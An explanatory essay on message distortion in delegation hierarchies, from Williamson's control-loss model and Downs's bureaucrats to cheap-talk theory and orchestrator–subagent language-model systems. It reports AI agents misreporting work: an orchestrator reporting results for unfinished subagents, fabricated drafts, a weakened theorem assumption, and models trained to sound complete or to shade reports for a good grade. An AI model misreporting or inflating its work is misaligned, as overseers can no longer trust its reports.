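# How Instructions Weaken and Reports Distort Across the Tiers of a Delegation Hierarchy

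## How orders and reports travel through tiers

In a delegation hierarchy, one person gives work to others, who may pass parts of it on to people below them. Companies, ministries and armies are organized this way, and more recently so are software systems in which one language model directs several others. Orders often lose some of their content and force on the way down, and reports often lose detail, doubt and bad news on the way up.

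The communication researchers Fulk and Mani define distortion as any modification of a message on its way to a receiver. They cite an estimate that managers spend between a third and two-thirds of their time communicating with subordinates. Scholars disagree about the cause of distortion. The economist Oliver Williamson, in a 1967 model of firm size, attributed the loss to the act of passing messages on, while the economist Anthony Downs blamed officials who bend orders to their own aims. On a third view, condensing messages is worth the loss because it spares the limited attention of the people at the top. Language models offer a new way to test these explanations, because they have no career interests that could affect how they summarize their work for another model.

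### A request and its answer

Suppose the director of a water company wants to know, before the autumn storms, whether any of its 40 pumps would fail in a flood. No pump may stop running during the check, because a town depends on them. The director explains this to a manager, who tells a worker to inspect the 40 pumps by Friday. The worker finds 37 pumps sound and two with worn seals, and cannot reach the last one because it is behind a locked gate. The worker records all of this in a page of notes. The manager, who has nine other pages of notes to read that day, sends the director one line saying that the pumps are in good order and two small repairs are under way.

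Each level in this chain is a tier. A hierarchy with n tiers has n − 1 links between top and bottom, so this company, with three tiers, has two. As the request passed down both links, it lost the reason for the inspection and one of its requirements. The worker never learned that the danger was a flood, and so had no reason to check whether the motors sit above the likely water line. The worker also never heard that the pumps had to keep running. On the way up, the report lost any mention of the locked gate, and the number of pumps inspected changed from 39 to 40.

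A message can be weakened or distorted at several points in a single handover. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) divides each handover into four steps: formulating the message, transmitting it, receiving it and remembering it. The recipient then formulates it again for the next person. The manager may have understood that the pumps had to stay on but forgotten by the time the worker came in.

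### Why there are tiers at all

The director could avoid all this by talking to the worker. With a handful of workers that is the sensible thing to do, but one person can direct only so many others. The number of subordinates one superior directs is the span of control, written s. With a span of 10, a director can direct ten people. To direct a hundred, the director needs ten managers in between, each with ten workers. If N is the number of workers at the bottom, the number of tiers is

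n = log_s N + 1,

rounded up to a whole number. For a hundred workers and a span of 10 that gives three tiers. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn work out the same case for a span of five and get four tiers, since five managers with five workers each cover only 25 people. The narrower span takes 25 supervisors where the wider one takes eleven, and every order crosses three links where it used to cross two. In return, each supervisor has more time for each subordinate, so each link may work better. Whether the company as a whole gains depends on which effect is larger.

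Ten is a realistic round figure for the span, though not a typical one. In *Span of Control*, Harter reports Gallup survey data showing that the average American manager oversaw 12.1 people in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier. A minority of very large teams raises that average. The median is about five or six, and 37% of managers oversee fewer than five people.

There is no agreed best span, and the political scientist Herbert Simon explained why in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), an attack on the management theory of the day. He described two proposals for one small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to the health officer, who is overloaded with detail, so the department should appoint a head nurse and a chief inspector in between. In the second, those two posts already exist, and the proposal is to abolish them because they delay every decision and keep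 well-trained staff from nursing and inspecting. Each proposal rests on a respectable principle (keep spans narrow, keep levels few), and the principles contradict each other. Simon also described a drawback of tiers that isn't visible in a single chain of director, manager and worker. When two people in different branches need something from each other, the request has to go up to a superior they share and come back down as an instruction. If the pump crew needs an electrician from another manager's team, a question between two workers crosses four links.

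### One language model directing others

Language models have a similar limit. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, define a model's context window as the fixed amount of text the model can process at once. A model working as an agent takes actions, such as opening files or running programs, and reads the results. Those results go into the window along with the model's instructions and its own earlier output, so a long task fills the window.

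A bigger context window helps less than one might expect. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, which describes a framework for personal AI agents, point out that a model's reasoning gets worse before the window is full, as relevant passages get lost among stale ones. They also cite earlier findings that models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long text, whatever the window's size. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, compares this with what the organization theorists March and Simon called bounded rationality, which means that people have too little attention, memory and computing power to weigh everything relevant to a decision, so organizations divide the problem up.

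Developers of AI agents have responded in the same way. An orchestrator is a language-model agent that splits a task, briefs other agents and combines what they return. A subagent works on one delegated part in its own context window. Lu and colleagues used such a team to translate a body of theoretical physics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The library came to about 227,000 lines, and they found that no single session could reliably hold the source papers, the existing code, the proof state and the intended theorem at once. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the company's programming agent Codex, describes the aim as keeping test logs and exploratory notes out of the main conversation, where they would bury the user's requirements. The subagents return summaries instead.

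It is easiest to see what an orchestrator passes to a subagent in Anthropic's products, because the company documents them closely. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window. It does not see the orchestrator's conversation, the files the orchestrator has read or the orchestrator's standing instructions. It has its own standing instructions, a list of tools and, in most cases, a file of project rules. Everything else it needs must be in the brief, which the orchestrator writes. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* adds that even when a user picks a subagent by name, the user's words go to the orchestrator, which writes the brief from them. Two built-in research subagents do not receive the file of project rules either, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must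 reach them, such as an order to ignore a certain folder.

Even less information travels back up than down. The subagent may have opened dozens of files and run a long series of commands, but only its final message returns to the orchestrator. Software scans that message for text that imitates instructions and may add a warning or a backslash, but it never removes or rewords anything. The orchestrator may then summarize the report again for the user, unless the user or developer has told it to pass the text on verbatim. A separate file preserves the subagent's working, and the orchestrator can usually reopen the subagent and ask for more detail, but only if it thinks to do so.

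The one exception on the way down is a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, so the orchestrator does not need to condense the background into a brief. A fork's report comes back like any other, as a final message without the intermediate steps.

These hierarchies are shallow compared with a government ministry. Anthropic's default allows three layers of subagents below the main agent, which makes four tiers, or five counting the human user. It also limits the whole tree to twenty subagents running at once. Codex is flatter, with defaults of six open agent threads and a single layer below the main agent, according to OpenAI's *Subagents* reference page. OpenAI justifies that default by the cost, delay and unpredictability that result when a broadly worded instruction sets off repeated rounds of delegation, and does not mention loss of meaning along the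 chain.

### Four things that can happen to a message

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn sort alterations to a message into omissions, additions and changes of content. Changes of content can usefully be divided further by whether they lean in a consistent direction.

*Omission* removes something, as with the locked gate and the missing reason for the inspection. Agents can also lose material from their own records. When an agent's context window fills, the software may replace the history with a summary, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on. The agent then builds on the faulty summary, and nothing in the text shows that anything is missing.

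*Random error* changes content in no particular direction, as when a tired manager writes "pump 17" instead of "pump 71". Lu and colleagues kept a plain-language description of their project alongside the computer-checked code. They found that in places the code was right but the description had drifted from it over successive edits.

*Systematic slant* changes orders or reports in the same direction each time. If ten managers misjudge the state of their pumps at random, their mistakes tend to cancel and the director's overall picture is roughly right, but if all ten describe worn seals as small repairs, the mistakes add up. Lu and colleagues' agents once added an assumption that made their theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller class of cases than the researchers intended. One such change can't establish a slant, but a series of changes that each made the job easier would.

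*Invention* adds something with no basis. The worker's notes contained nothing about repairs being under way. Anthropic acknowledges that in earlier versions of its programming agent, Claude Code, the orchestrator sometimes reported results for a subagent that had not finished. In Waites's system, one agent drafts documents and another, with access to the sources, checks them. The checker classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. That figure is hard to generalize from because it comes from a working system rather than a controlled experiment, it covers one family of models, and the judge was a language model.

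### Three causes, and a test to tell them apart

The kind of change does not settle its cause. The locked gate could have vanished from the manager's line for any of three reasons.

The manager may have had room for only one line, which is too short to describe each of the forty pumps. This is compression loss, in which information is left out because the message is too short to hold all the evidence, regardless of what the sender wants.

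Or the manager was supposed to have the gate unlocked and doesn't want the director to find out. This is interest-driven distortion, a change that serves the sender's aims. *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment* credits Simon with an early list of conditions under which information travels upward: telling the boss has no unpleasant consequences for the sender, the boss would hear of it anyway, or the boss needs it to deal with superiors and would be embarrassed without it. The list suggests that the news most likely to stay below is unwelcome news, like the locked gate, that nobody else will report and the boss can manage without.

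The last possibility arises when a language model takes the manager's place. Developers train models partly by rewarding some outputs over others. If the rewarded reports tended to sound complete, the model may write that it checked all forty pumps even when it had room to mention the one it missed. This is learned reporting bias, a slant that comes from training.

One can tell these causes apart by asking whether the distortion would vanish if sender and receiver wanted exactly the same thing, and whether it would vanish if message length and the reader's attention were unlimited.

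| Cause | Gone if both wanted the same thing? | Gone if room and attention had no limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Compression loss | No | Yes |
| Interest-driven distortion | Yes | No |
| Learned reporting bias | No | No |

The question about aims has a precedent in Williamson. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote him as holding that some loss would remain even if subordinates' objectives matched those of their superiors perfectly. The question about limits assumes that the manager may write at any length and the director will read every word, but that the director still depends on what the manager chooses to write. It does not assume that the director has truly unlimited attention, because such a director could inspect all forty pumps in person and would need no manager.

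Real cases do not always fit neatly into one row. A manager with one line to fill has to leave something out, and may choose to omit whatever is embarrassing. Matching aims would prevent that, and unlimited room might too, since the manager could no longer use brevity as an excuse. The answer to both questions is then yes, because two causes are at work together. Some plain slips, such as writing 17 for 71, can happen even between people with identical aims and unlimited room, so they get the same two answers as learned reporting bias. Unlike a bias, however, slips do not consistently err in one direction. The label "learned" also depends on the assumption that training did not give the model an aim of its own. If the model had such an aim, such as securing a good grade whatever the facts, and shaded its reports to serve it, then matching aims would remove the distortion and it would count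 as interest-driven.

Researchers can't test either question directly on a ministry, because they can't give two officials identical aims or a minister endless patience. They have to look for situations that come close, such as a change in who gains from good news or a form with more space on it. Part of the job is easier with a subagent. An experimenter can give the same model the same evidence twice, allow it a paragraph the first time and ten pages the second, and compare both reports with the full record of what it did.

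## The view that transmission itself loses control

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how messages change when nobody gains by changing them. In experiments he published in 1920 and 1932, people passed a passage down a line, each working only from the previous person's version, a procedure known as serial reproduction. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, events changed places in the story, and some opinions turned into their opposites. Bartlett also had 18 people redraw an owl in turn, each working from the previous sketch, and the final drawing was recognizably a cat.

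In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, Bartlett wrote that the participants were often pleased with their work and believed they had kept everything important, dropping at most some inessential details. People who don't notice a change have no reason to correct it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also cite Roediger and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that virtually every experiment they could find with this method agreed with Bartlett, and that errors became more likely as the chain grew longer.

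In 1941 Tresselt and Spragg gave participants information beforehand to put them in a particular frame of mind, and this affected both how much the message changed and in which direction. People who share the same expectation can therefore slant a message consistently even when they gain nothing from doing so.

Loss rates from a laboratory don't carry over to a company, where a manager can save the director's email or go back and ask what it meant. Williamson needed only a weaker conclusion from Bartlett, that part of a message changes at each handover even when everyone tries to preserve it.

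Williamson connected this to a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding in a 1966 lecture to the American Economic Association. Boulding argued that almost all organizations give their decision-makers false images, and that the people at the top of the largest and most authoritarian ones will probably be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". He thought this might be the most basic reason why organizations eventually stop benefiting from growth. Williamson built a theory on size alone, but Boulding's remark mixes two possible causes, since size adds tiers while authoritarian rule makes people afraid to report bad news.

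### What one more tier costs

Economists had long struggled to explain why companies stop growing. A farmer may run out of land, but fixed resources like land matter little in industry, as Mookherjee (2009) points out in *Incentives in Hierarchies*. Many people suspected that the scarce resource was top managers' time and attention, which is hard to model. Williamson (1967) found a simple way to model it in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*.

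Suppose the water company buys a neighboring company with another 40 pumps. The director already works full days, so the company puts a regional manager between the director and the two pump managers. Williamson argued that adding a tier like this reduces both the quality and the quantity of the director's information.

Quality falls because everything is now retold one more time. News of the locked gate used to cross two links and now crosses three. Quantity falls because the director's attention was already full, and spreading it over twice as many pumps leaves the director knowing less about each. Orders suffer in the same two ways, because they cross an extra link and a director with 80 pumps to think about gives less detailed instructions for each.

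The argument about quantity holds only if the director was fully occupied before the purchase. A director with free time could take on the new pumps without giving anything up, and only the extra retelling would reduce control.

Williamson called the combined effect control loss. He held that it persists even without conflicting aims, though they would make it worse. If he is right, bonuses and threats can't cure it, because they work by changing what people want. Hiring more loyal staff would not be enough either, but a company might reduce the loss by keeping better records or removing a tier.

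The loss of quantity is a case of compression loss. The loss of quality also includes plain slips, which unlimited attention would not prevent.

### The model step by step

The compliance parameter, a, is the fraction of a superior's intentions that one subordinate satisfies. If a is 0.9 on every link, a hierarchy with three tiers carries out 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of what the top tier intended. With n tiers the share is a^(n−1), and the control loss is 1 − a^(n−1). The rate can differ between links. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 90% of instructions survive the first link and 95% of those survive the second, so 85.5% reach the worker. Multiplying the rates assumes that no later tier restores what an earlier one lost, an assumption some economists dispute.

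With a span of s, the bottom tier has s^(n−1) workers, and only they produce anything. A worker who carried out the top's intentions in full would produce one unit. Control loss scales this down, so total output is

Q = (as)^(n−1).

Each new tier multiplies the workforce by the span, s, but output only by a × s, where a is compliance. With a span of 8 and compliance of 0.8, eight times as many workers produce 6.4 times as much.

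Next come wages. Workers earn w0, and people in each higher tier earn β times as much as those just below them, where β is greater than 1 but smaller than s. Adding up the tiers from the bottom gives a wage bill of

W = w0[s^(n−1) + βs^(n−2) + … + β^(n−1)] = w0(s^n − β^n)/(s − β).

Williamson simplified this by leaving out β^n, which is small compared with s^n, so the wage bill is approximately w0·s^n/(s − β). For a firm with three tiers, a span of 8 and a β of 1.5, the approximation is too high by less than 1%.

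If P is the price of one unit after paying for materials, profit is

π = P(as)^(n−1) − w0·s^n/(s − β).

It helps to divide this by the number of workers:

profit per worker = P·a^(n−1) − w0·s/(s − β).

The cost on the right does not contain n. Managers add nearly the same amount to the cost of each worker however tall the firm is, because the higher tiers have so few people. But revenue per worker shrinks with every added tier. Control loss can therefore stop a firm from growing even if labor and materials cost the same at every size.

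To find the most profitable number of tiers, treat n as a continuous quantity and set the derivative of profit to zero. At that point the extra revenue from a slightly taller hierarchy just covers the extra wages:

P(as)^(n−1)·ln(as) = w0·s^n·ln(s)/(s − β).

Dividing both sides by P·s^(n−1)·ln(as) leaves the share of intentions that reaches the bottom:

a^(n−1) = (w0/P) × s/(s − β) × ln(s)/ln(as).

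Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the best number of tiers, n*:

n* = 1 + (1/ln a)[ln(w0/P) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(as))].

Suppose the span is 8, each tier earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and a worker's wage is half the price of a unit. The table shows the result for three levels of compliance. A real firm needs a whole number of tiers, so the third column gives the whole number with the highest profit.

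| Compliance per link, a | n* | Best whole number of tiers | Workers in the bottom tier | Share of the top's intentions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.7 | 3 | 64 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 5 | 4,096 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 10.0 | 10 | about 134 million | 63% |

The shares in the last column are similar because the firms have the same break-even point. Counting managers' pay, each worker costs about 61.5% of the price of a unit. A firm makes money only while the bottom tier carries out more than 61.5% of the top's intentions, and in every row one more tier would take the share below that. A firm with compliance of 0.8 falls below break-even at its third link, and one with compliance of 0.95 at its tenth.

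Small changes in compliance greatly affect how large a firm can grow. Raising compliance from 0.90 to 0.95 lifts the limit from about 4,000 workers to more than the American private sector had in 1994. That sector had 123 million workers, according to Canbäck (2002) in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a doctoral thesis on Williamson's ideas. With perfect compliance, there is no limit, so researchers have looked for ways to improve each handover. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, for example, uses simulations to compare mentoring with other remedies in hierarchies of three to 11 levels.

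### Wide or tall

So far a has been the same whatever the span. But a wider span leaves a manager less time for each subordinate, so Williamson also considered a version in which compliance falls as the span grows:

a(s) = exp(−ks²).

The constant k sets how quickly compliance falls. With this formula one can compare wide, short hierarchies with narrow, tall ones.

This example uses the firm with 4,096 workers and the same wages as before, with k set so that compliance is still 0.90 at a span of 8. In the last two columns, the price of one unit is 1.

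| Span | Tiers | Compliance per link | Share of intentions carried out | Wages per worker, including managers | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.66 | 28% | 0.55 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.90 | 66% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.97 | 85% | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.99 | 92% | 1.95 | −1.03 |

With the narrowest span, the firm carries out the largest share of top management's intentions, even though orders cross twelve links. But this span is far too expensive, because the firm employs almost as many managers as workers. A span of 4 is the best of the four, slightly ahead of 8. Halving the span from 8 to 4 adds two links, but each link loses so much less that the total loss is smaller.

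Mookherjee reports that Williamson used this formula to find that larger firms have more tiers and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that the finding depends on the formula, and the example supports that suspicion. Suppose compliance fell with the square root of the span, as exp(−k√s), and again stood at 0.90 for a span of 8. The share of intentions carried out would then be 64% at a span of either 16 or 4. The wider firm would earn 0.09 per worker while the narrower one lost 0.16, because the wider firm pays fewer managers. This reverses the ranking, and Bartlett's experiments don't indicate which curve is right. The choice between wide and tall depends on how quickly managers lose touch with their subordinates as the span grows, which someone would have to measure.

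### What the compliance parameter stands for

The model's main weakness is that Williamson assumed *a* without explaining it. Mookherjee observes that the experiments on serial reproduction serve only as motivation, and that the model also assumes the rate at which wages rise from tier to tier. If *a* is 0.9, managers could be garbling a tenth of what they hear, or understanding everything and ignoring a tenth of it. The predictions about firm size would be the same, so even a perfect match between the model and real firms would not show that transmission causes the loss of control.

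Other economists have tried to derive the loss from incentives. Calvo and Wellisz, and later Qian, traced it to workers who put in less effort when their superiors can't watch them closely. In 2009, Mookherjee judged that nobody had yet fully explained either compliance or the wage pattern this way.

It is also unclear what one would measure. Williamson defined a as a fraction of the superior's intentions, but in setting out the model van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also describe it as the fraction of a subordinate's work that contributes to the superior's objectives. These two fractions can differ. The worker at the water company inspected 39 of 40 pumps, which looks like compliance of about 0.98, but never checked whether a flood would reach the motors. Compliance was much lower, perhaps close to zero, if judged by the question the director needed answered. Yet the worker may have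 spent the whole week on useful work, since worn seals need to be found whether or not there is a flood.

An intention can have several parts that matter to different degrees, and the superior may never have listed them. A researcher who wants a single number must decide which parts to count and how much weight to give each, so two careful researchers could get different values of a from the same handover.

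### What firm sizes can show

Large firms have not taken over the economy, which suggests that size has drawbacks. Canbäck reports that large American manufacturers employed 16 million people in 1979 and 11 million in 1994, while total private employment grew by 24 million. But these figures don't establish that lost messages are the reason, because automation could have reduced the number of workers, and any disadvantage that grows with size would hold large firms back.

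Williamson applied the model to data from 500 of the largest American firms. Canbäck reports that the best number of tiers was between four and seven. In the worked example with a span of 8, that range corresponds to compliance between about 0.87 and 0.93. The firms whose tiers Canbäck counted averaged 7.9 tiers, which would correspond to compliance of about 0.94. Since nobody can measure compliance that precisely, the model fits either finding.

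Canbäck also tested whether taller firms perform worse, using a sample of the 784 largest American manufacturers in 1998. Canbäck examined four drawbacks of size that Williamson had proposed in later work: alienated employees, insulated managers, weak incentives and distorted communication. Canbäck measured distorted communication by counting tiers, with data for 386 firms, and also considered measuring how long decisions take, from spotting a problem to resolving it, but found no workable way to collect the data.

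Larger firms had more tiers, as expected, and the number of employees accounted for 75% of the variation in the measure. We can infer little about communication from this, however, because a firm with more workers and limited spans of control needs more tiers whether or not its messages get distorted.

The link between tiers and performance was much weaker. After allowing for the other factors, firms with more tiers were slightly less profitable and grew slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Canbäck (2004), in a journal summary also called *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, classed the result as inconclusive, with a p-value of 21.2%. If distorted communication did no harm, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in five. The thesis concludes that distorted communication does not seem to be an important source of the disadvantages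 of size.

The same analysis found more support for two of the other drawbacks. Firms with insulated managers grew more slowly, and firms with weak incentives were less profitable. But these measures were also indirect. Canbäck judged insulation by the age of the company and how long its leaders had worked there, and incentives by spending on research and development as a share of sales. An old company may grow slowly because its market is old, whether or not its managers are insulated.

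The result for tiers is weaker evidence against Williamson than it may seem. The firms were all of similar height, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 tiers and none above ten, which leaves little variation to study. The model also doesn't imply that tall firms should do worse. In the worked example, the firm with compliance of 0.95 has the most tiers and the largest total profit, because good compliance allows it to grow so tall. Testing the theory would require measuring how much of a message survives a handover, which a count of tiers doesn't show.

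Canbäck also finds it unclear why information should degrade more on its way through a firm than over a similar distance in the market, and better data would not solve this problem. If two separate companies also misunderstand each other's orders, lost information is no reason for them to stay separate.

By then Williamson had given up the 1967 argument as an explanation of firm size. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) asks what would happen if two firms merged and the new head office left both alone except where intervening would clearly bring a gain. The two water companies, for example, could buy their seals together and otherwise carry on as before. Most decisions would never pass between the firms and the new head office, so the merged company should do at least as well as the separate ones. Control loss therefore limits the size of a firm only if all decisions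 have to go through head office.

This objection does not undermine Bartlett's finding. An order that does have to cross three links can still change on the way, whether or not such changes explain why firms stop growing.

Williamson turned to incentives to explain the limit on firm size. If the owner of a small supplier sells it to its main customer but stays on as manager and keeps its profits, the manager no longer owns the machines and so gains by running them hard and skipping maintenance. The buyer now controls the accounts and can shrink the manager's profit by lowering the price it pays for the supplier's goods. The merged firm may avoid these abuses by paying the manager a salary instead, but then the manager has less reason to keep costs down. The merger therefore has a drawback even if every message between the manager and the buyer arrives intact.

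## The view that intermediaries' interests distort the message

Someone who passes a message on may have a reason to change it. Two economists developed this explanation in books about government: Gordon Tullock, a former American diplomat, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), and Anthony Downs in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

### Reporting what earns promotion

Coyne's *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction* summarizes Tullock's argument that because a government office makes no profit, its officials can advance only by impressing their superiors. According to Tullock, officials work to satisfy their "sovereigns", the people with power over their careers. He called people too distant to affect an official's career "spectators".

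The same thing can happen in a company. The water company's director rarely sees the pumps and judges the manager largely by the manager's own reports. A manager who wants promotion therefore has a reason to write that all is well.

Tullock returned to the subject in *Economic Hierarchies* (1992), which *Long Review* quotes at length. One passage describes a mid-level diplomat who might organize junior staff to send the ambassador "systematically biased positive data about his own activities". In another, a colleague of Tullock's was working on his bridge game because the ambassador liked bridge, and Tullock could not get him to say anything about the politics of the country where he was posted. If that was typical of him, his reports lacked much of what they could have included because he had never bothered to learn it.

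These stories come from an insider who left the service, and they don't show how common such behavior is. Tullock also gave an explanation that doesn't depend on ambition. He compared a bureaucracy to the game of whispering down the lane, in which players pass a message from ear to ear. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, he wrote that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. Williamson proposed the same cause two years later.

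Tullock's remedy for the whispering problem was to let lower officials make more decisions, so that fewer messages have to pass between tiers. But this also gives those officials more freedom to pursue their own aims, so an organization that has both problems can reduce whispering and make self-interested behavior worse.

### Downs's officials

*A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) is a short conference paper that presents the hypotheses of a book of about 180,000 words with almost none of the supporting argument. Downs assumed that officials act out of self-interest at least part of the time, and sorted them into five types by what else they care about. The last column of the table applies the types to the manager who reports on the pumps.

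| Type | What the official wants | What might happen to the pump report |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | Power, income and prestige | The manager presents the inspection as a personal success |
| Conserver | Security and convenience | The manager leaves out anything that could lead to a reorganization |
| Zealot | The victory of one narrow policy | The manager blames every fault on the old pumps, having long wanted new ones |
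| Advocate | The good of a whole department or organization | The manager admits problems to colleagues but hides them from outsiders |
| Statesman | The good of society | The manager mentions the locked gate |

Even statesmen enjoy influence, according to Downs. Wikisum's *Downs*, students' notes on his 1967 book, explains that each post pushes its holder toward certain behavior, so most natural statesmen end up acting like another type, usually advocates. If that is right, replacing a dishonest manager with an honest one may not help for long.

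Downs thought that the slants in reports would not cancel out, even though the motives behind them varied. He expected reports reaching the top of a tall hierarchy to be too optimistic and to agree too much with what the leaders already believed and wanted. These two tendencies usually reinforce each other, since most leaders want to hear that their plans are working. They conflict when a leader is a pessimist. If the director is convinced that the old pumps are failing, a manager eager to please will exaggerate the wear on their seals.

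Orders change on the way down for similar reasons. An order from the top is usually general, so each official has to work out what it means for the next tier. Downs argued that officials choose the interpretation that suits them, their section or a policy they favor. Suppose the director says to get the pumps ready for the storms. The manager, who wants to avoid overtime, turns this into an inspection that a worker can finish by Friday. The worker, who dislikes ladders, checks only what can be seen from the ground. Each can defend their reading, but nobody has checked whether water could reach the motors. Downs warned that in a hierarchy with many tiers, the people at the bottom may spend much of their time on things completely unrelated to the goals at the top. He later called this authority leakage in a 1966 paper, which Econlib's *bureaucratic information gathering* discusses.

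Leakage can do good when the order is bad. Coyne describes how Paul Bremer, who ran the American-led administration of Iraq from 2003, dismissed thousands of members of the former ruling party from government and military posts. Major General David Petraeus defied the policy and set up programs to employ them. Coyne regards the dismissals as a mistake Bremer made without enough local knowledge. Petraeus's defiance was more open than the quiet reinterpretation Downs had in mind, but it still counts as control loss, even if Iraq was better off as a result.

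Downs held that distortions tend to add up from tier to tier under many common conditions. If the officials on each of six links pass on half of what they receive, only 1/64 of the original information, or 1.6%, reaches the top. This would happen even if all six were perfectly loyal and merely short of space. If instead they pass on a single figure and each adds three percentage points, a department that is 75% ready for the storms looks 93% ready. These errors build up only because every official exaggerates in the same direction, which is better evidence that something other than a lack of space is distorting the message.

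### What a director can believe

If managers always exaggerate, as in Downs's account, an experienced director should learn to discount what they say. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the director does. They studied cheap talk, the economists' term for messages that are free to send and that the receiver can't check.

Suppose a repair will take anywhere from 0 to 100 days, with every length equally likely. Only the manager knows how long it will take. The director wants to set a deadline that matches the true length, while the manager wants one ten days longer. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual deadline and the one they want.

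The manager can't just report the number of days, because if the director believed it, the manager would add ten. If the director subtracted ten, the manager would add 20, and so on without end. But the director can believe a vaguer message. Suppose the manager says only "short" or "long", where "short" means fewer than x days. The director then sets the deadline in the middle of the reported range, which is x/2 for "short" and (x + 100)/2 for "long".

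For this to work, a manager whose repair takes exactly x days must have no preference between the two deadlines. That manager wants x + 10 days, so x + 10 must lie halfway between them:

x + 10 = ½[x/2 + (x + 100)/2] = x/2 + 25

This gives x = 30 and deadlines of 15 and 65 days. A manager with a 29-day repair prefers a deadline of 39 days, which is closer to 15 than to 65, and so truthfully says "short". A manager with a 31-day repair prefers 41 days, which is closer to 65, and says "long".

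The director can't get a more precise answer than this. To keep the manager honest, each category has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 40 days here. Three categories would need more than 0 + 40 + 80 = 120 days, and there are only 100. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a bias of b, the manager can use N categories only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A manager who wants five extra days can use up to three categories, and one who wants one extra day can use up to seven. If the bias is 25 days or more, the director can't believe anything the manager reports.

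In this model, the manager's reports never make the director too optimistic, since repairs that the manager calls "long" do take 65 days on average. The director loses detail because the manager's interests differ from the director's. The result looks much like compression loss, even though the manager had no limit on the length of the report. Managers can mislead a director systematically only if the director misjudges their aims or is too busy to correct for them. Downs's types suggest how a director could misjudge those aims, since a climber and a statesman may write identical reports.

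Hiring more capable people may not help either. *Advice and Competence* (2025), a theoretical study of political leaders and government agencies, finds that more competent advisers often give less informative advice, even though they have better information.

### Passing it through another tier

Suppose the company now puts a regional manager between the manager and the director. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to chains like this, in which every intermediary has their own aims.

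In the first cases studied, each person follows a fixed rule. The regional manager hears "short", expects a repair of about 15 days, and must decide whether to pass the word on. Suppose the regional manager wants 20 extra days, twice as many as the manager wants. The ideal deadline would then be 35 days, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so the regional manager passes on the truth. Any regional manager who wants up to 25 extra days would do the same. Even with ten such people in a row, the director would still hear the right word.

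A regional manager who wants 80 extra days says "long" whatever they hear, because their ideal deadline is 95 days even after hearing "short". The director knows this, so they ignore the message and set a deadline of 50 days for every repair.

So in these cases the message gets through intact unless someone in the chain is too biased to pass it on, in which case it becomes worthless. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and adding one never improves the information. In Williamson's formula, by contrast, every link removes a share of what is left. The result also qualifies Downs's claim about cumulative distortion, because a moderate difference in aims at each of ten tiers need not distort the message.

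*Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) gives an example in which two extremely biased intermediaries do less harm than one. The manager tells each of them separately how long the repair will take, and both report to the director. If their reports disagree, the director assumes that the repair takes no time and sets a deadline of zero days. Both intermediaries would hate that deadline, so neither will lie if they expect the other to tell the truth. But the two could agree beforehand to say "long", and then the director would never see a disagreement.

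The results are stranger when an intermediary acts unpredictably. Suppose the manager wants 30 extra days, which is so many that the director would believe nothing the manager said directly. The regional manager wants ten days fewer than the repair needs. The formulas in the appendix give an arrangement in which the manager says "short" for repairs of under 20 days and the regional manager always passes this on, but when the manager says "long", the regional manager changes it to "short" three times out of eight. The director knows this and sets a deadline of 40 days for "short" and 60 for "long".

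This works because the regional manager's tampering lets a manager report "short" without getting too tight a deadline. Without the tampering, the director would respond to "short" with a deadline of about ten days. Now the word also covers many longer repairs, so the director sets a deadline of 40 days, and a manager with a ten-day repair gets exactly the 30 extra days they wanted. An intermediary who regularly changes the message therefore slightly reduces the director's typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared miss, from 28.9 days to 27.1.

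People in real offices do not choose what to report at random, and Ambrus and colleagues point out that they don't have to. If others are slightly unsure how biased the regional manager is, the manager's reports will look random to them even if the manager follows a definite rule.

If interests can block or improve a message depending on who talks to whom, a director might design the hierarchy with this in mind. Migrow's *Designing Communication Hierarchies to Elicit Information* finds that the best design groups employees with similar biases together. Under simple conditions, this design has a single intermediary who reports to the director.

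### Why lazy supervisors do not limit size

Interests affect how hard people work as well as what they say, which suggested another explanation for Williamson's limit on the size of firms. If supervisors are lazy, the people under them can be lazier still, and a firm with many tiers might stop functioning even if every order arrived intact. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tested this idea in a 1978 model, which Mookherjee goes through in detail.

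In the model, supervisors make random checks. A worker caught idling loses pay for the idle time, and everyone else gets a full week's wages. A supervisor with more workers checks each one less often, so each works less. An owner who supervises everyone alone therefore can't expand for long.

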